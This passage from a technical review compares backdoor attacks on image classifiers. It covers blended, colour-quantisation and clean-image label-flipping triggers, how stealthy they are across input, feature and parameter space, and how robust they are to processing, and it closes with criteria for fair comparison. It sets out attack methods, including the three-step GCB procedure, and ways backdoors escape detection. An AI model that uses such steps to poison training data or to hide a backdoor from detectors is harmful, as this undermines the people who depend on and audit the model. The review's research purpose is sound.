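Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) tested this trade-off with very few poisoned images in *The Eminence in Shadow*. Their attack blends an optimised pattern φ into each image at a ratio α, using the same formula as the blended-picture attack. They choose φ so that triggered images from all classes have similar features, in a region between the classes where few ordinary images lie. A handful of poisoned images can then change the label the classifier assigns to that whole region. To test the effect of trigger strength, they varied α from 0.05 to 0.2 while poisoning 0.01%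 of the training set (5 images for CIFAR-10).

The attack had modest success at α = 0.05. Success rose sharply as α increased and was close to 100% at the upper end of the range, while clean accuracy changed little. With φ fixed, raising α from 0.05 to 0.2 lowers PSNR by 12 dB. At 0.2, a pixel can change by up to 51 levels. Feng and colleagues call the poisoned images visually indistinguishable from clean ones, but their evidence is a set of example pictures.

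In their paper's subtitle, "robust" means resistant to defences that detect triggered images or repair the network. An attack that resists those defences may still fail after blur or compression, so the strength test covers stealth and success but not robustness to transformations.

The trade-off weakens when the attacker can change the pattern or poison more images. The effect of poisoning more images is easy to miss in a comparison. The next table shows results from Tajalli and colleagues for a ResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64-by-64-pixel images. The last two columns give attack success in per cent.

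| Trigger | PSNR (dB) | 5% poisoned | 0.3% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 26.5 | 100.0 | 94.0 |
| Blended picture | 20.9 | 99.4 | 84.2 |
| Warp (WaNet) | 26.6 | 99.9 | 87.9 |
| Colour quantisation (BppAttack) | 40.6 | 98.4 | 4.7 |

BppAttack seems to avoid the trade-off at the higher poisoning rate, where its PSNR is 14 dB above the patch's and its success rate is almost the same, but it fails at the lower rate, where the patch still works. The choice of network can matter as much as the poisoning rate. With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, BppAttack succeeded 99.8% of the time on a ResNet-18 but only 3.5% of the time on a small vision transformer, where the patch still succeeded every time.

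An attacker who controls training has another way to make a trigger robust. Xue and colleagues, for example, used feature-consistency training to make a noise trigger survive JPEG compression without making the noise stronger.

An attacker can also sacrifice clean accuracy, which a comparison of only triggers and their success rates would miss. In Eggen and colleagues' attack, the attacker can trade the trigger's visibility against success by adjusting how strongly the edited weights amplify the chosen direction and how heavily the optimisation penalises large pixel changes. The edits lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94% to 89% in one case and to 91% in another. On a set of medical images, accuracy fell from 93% to 84%.

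### Stealth inside the network

A trigger that barely changes an image can still leave clear traces in the network. Tajalli and colleagues measured ten attacks in three spaces:

- Input space: how much the trigger changes the image.
- Feature space: how far triggered images separate from clean ones in the network's last layer before the output.
- Parameter space: whether the backdoor depends on a few channels that respond strongly to the trigger or have unusual influence on the output.

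The experiments used ResNet-18 networks trained on four datasets, mostly at two poisoning rates, for a total of 76 combinations. The table gives average percentile ranks for six attacks, where 0 is the smallest trace and 1 the largest. Adap-Patch uses several patches and is designed to make triggered images resemble clean ones in feature space. DFBA edits a trained model without training data.

| Attack | Attacker controls | Input | Feature | Parameter |
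|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Data | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| BppAttack | Training | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Adap-Patch | Data | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Narcissus | Data | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Grond | Training | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| DFBA | Model | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

BppAttack changed the images least, but its traces in the network were about as large as those of BadNets. Adap-Patch had the smallest traces in feature space. Grond had the smallest in parameter space because it limits the sensitivity of individual channels during training.

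Scores within input space ranked the attacks similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.66. Between input space and parameter space, the average was −0.24. Tajalli and colleagues treat this negative correlation as evidence of a trade-off, in which hiding the trigger in the image makes the backdoor more conspicuous in the weights. But when they allowed for the similarity between results from the same attack, the 95% interval ran from −0.41 to 0.07, so the data are also compatible with no relationship.

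There is stronger evidence that one kind of score can't replace another. Average agreement was 0.50 higher within spaces than across them, with an interval from 0.28 to 0.62.

A failed backdoor can also look stealthy, because the network has learned little that would leave a trace. The smallest feature-space trace in the study came from an Adap-Patch model whose attack succeeded only 41.6% of the time. But failed backdoors don't explain the overall result, because the same attacks ranked first in each space after the researchers removed every model with a success rate below 60%. They also trained Adap-Patch 15 times in its most successful setting, and 13 of those runs reached a success rate of at least 80%.

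In input space, stealth and attack success hardly conflicted. BppAttack and DFBA changed the images least and still had success rates near 100%. In the other two spaces, the attacks that left the smallest traces had lower success rates. Tajalli and colleagues did not compress, blur or move the triggered images, so an attack that was both stealthy and successful in their tests could still fail under those changes.

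### Changing labels and leaving the images alone

Stealth can also mean that the backdoor doesn't noticeably lower clean accuracy. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the word mainly in this sense. In a clean-image attack, a dishonest annotator changes some labels but leaves every training image unaltered, so PSNR can't detect the poisoning.

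A clean-image attack changes only the labels, so its trigger must be something that already occurs in the training images. Ordinary test images can contain it too, and the network may misclassify them. Relabelling more images makes the attack stronger but also causes more of these mistakes. Across six datasets, FLIP, an earlier clean-image attack, often succeeded more than half the time only when it lowered accuracy by more than 8 points on average.

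The attack by Xu and colleagues, GCB, looks for a feature that the network can learn from fewer relabelled images:

1. Train an image generator to make two versions of each picture. Both should look like natural images of the same class, but a second network must be able to tell them apart. For most datasets, the versions differed mainly in colour.
2. Use the second network to score the real training images, and give the target label to the 1% of images from other classes that show the chosen feature most strongly.
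3. At test time, redraw an image with the generator so that it shows the feature clearly.

On CIFAR-10, this attack succeeded 100% of the time with a clean accuracy of 92.6%. With 0.1% of the eligible images relabelled, it succeeded 98.5% of the time. On CIFAR-100, the same reduction cut success from 96.7% to 45.9%, so its success still depends on the poisoning rate.

Xu and colleagues then processed the test images. The table gives clean accuracy and then attack success, in per cent.

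| Processing at test time | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6 / 100 | 70.1 / 96.7 |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 77.6 / 100 | 57.4 / 96.7 |
| Random colour shift | 84.4 / 98.4 | 63.7 / 95.7 |
| Colours reduced to 5 bits | 84.9 / 100 | 30.4 / 72.8 |
| Random affine transformation | 84.2 / 100 | 54.2 / 86.1 |
| Gaussian blur, 3 pixels wide | 40.7 / 100 | 25.3 / 67.1 |

On CIFAR-10, the trigger survived every kind of processing that Xu and colleagues tried. Their main test covered four kinds and left out the blur. They write that clean accuracy fell by more than 10% in every case, but the loss was only about 8 points for three of the four. When they applied the same four during training instead, attack success stayed between 97.6% and 100%, and clean accuracy between 91.8% and 93.0%.

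The trigger was less robust on CIFAR-100, particularly to blur and colour reduction. Those results are hard to interpret because the networks could barely classify clean images either. The 100% success after blurring on CIFAR-10 is also hard to interpret, because clean accuracy had fallen to 40.7%.

The comparison with other attacks is also doubtful. Without the blur, the CIFAR-100 networks with BadNets and GCB backdoors were both about 70% accurate on clean images. With it, the BadNets network was still 70.2% accurate, but the GCB network was only 25.3% accurate. The backdoors are unlikely to explain such a large difference. The blur or the networks' training probably differed, and if so, the table can't show which trigger is more robust to blur.

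GCB therefore reduces the trade-off between attack success and clean accuracy, and its trigger survives much ordinary processing. However, about 450 CIFAR-10 training images have the wrong label, which a person checking them could notice. The attacker also has to redraw each test image, and in these experiments the generator needed the image's true class as input.

### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

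To compare the robustness of two triggers, researchers need to keep the other conditions the same:

- the dataset, image size, network, training program and target class;
- what the attacker controls, including whether the attacker may change labels;
- the number of poisoned images, as a count as well as a percentage;
- the largest acceptable loss of clean accuracy;
- the processing software, its range of strengths, and whether it acts on training images, test images or both.

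Researchers comparing two triggers can adjust them to the same level of stealth, but PSNR alone is not enough to establish that they match. A better test would combine PSNR with SSIM or LPIPS, score the training and test images separately, and show both triggers to the same people under the same conditions. For papers that claim the whole attack is stealthy, not just the trigger, Tajalli and colleagues recommend reporting at least one measure from each of the three spaces.

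Next, each trigger has to work on unprocessed images, for example at least 95% of the time over several training runs. A trigger that can't do this at the agreed level of stealth fails on attack success, and its robustness curve wouldn't show whether later failures came from processing or from the model learning the trigger poorly.

For the triggers that pass, researchers can plot attack success and clean accuracy against processing strength. As controls, the plot should also show how often the backdoored network gives the target label to processed images without the trigger, and how often a clean network gives it to processed images with the trigger.
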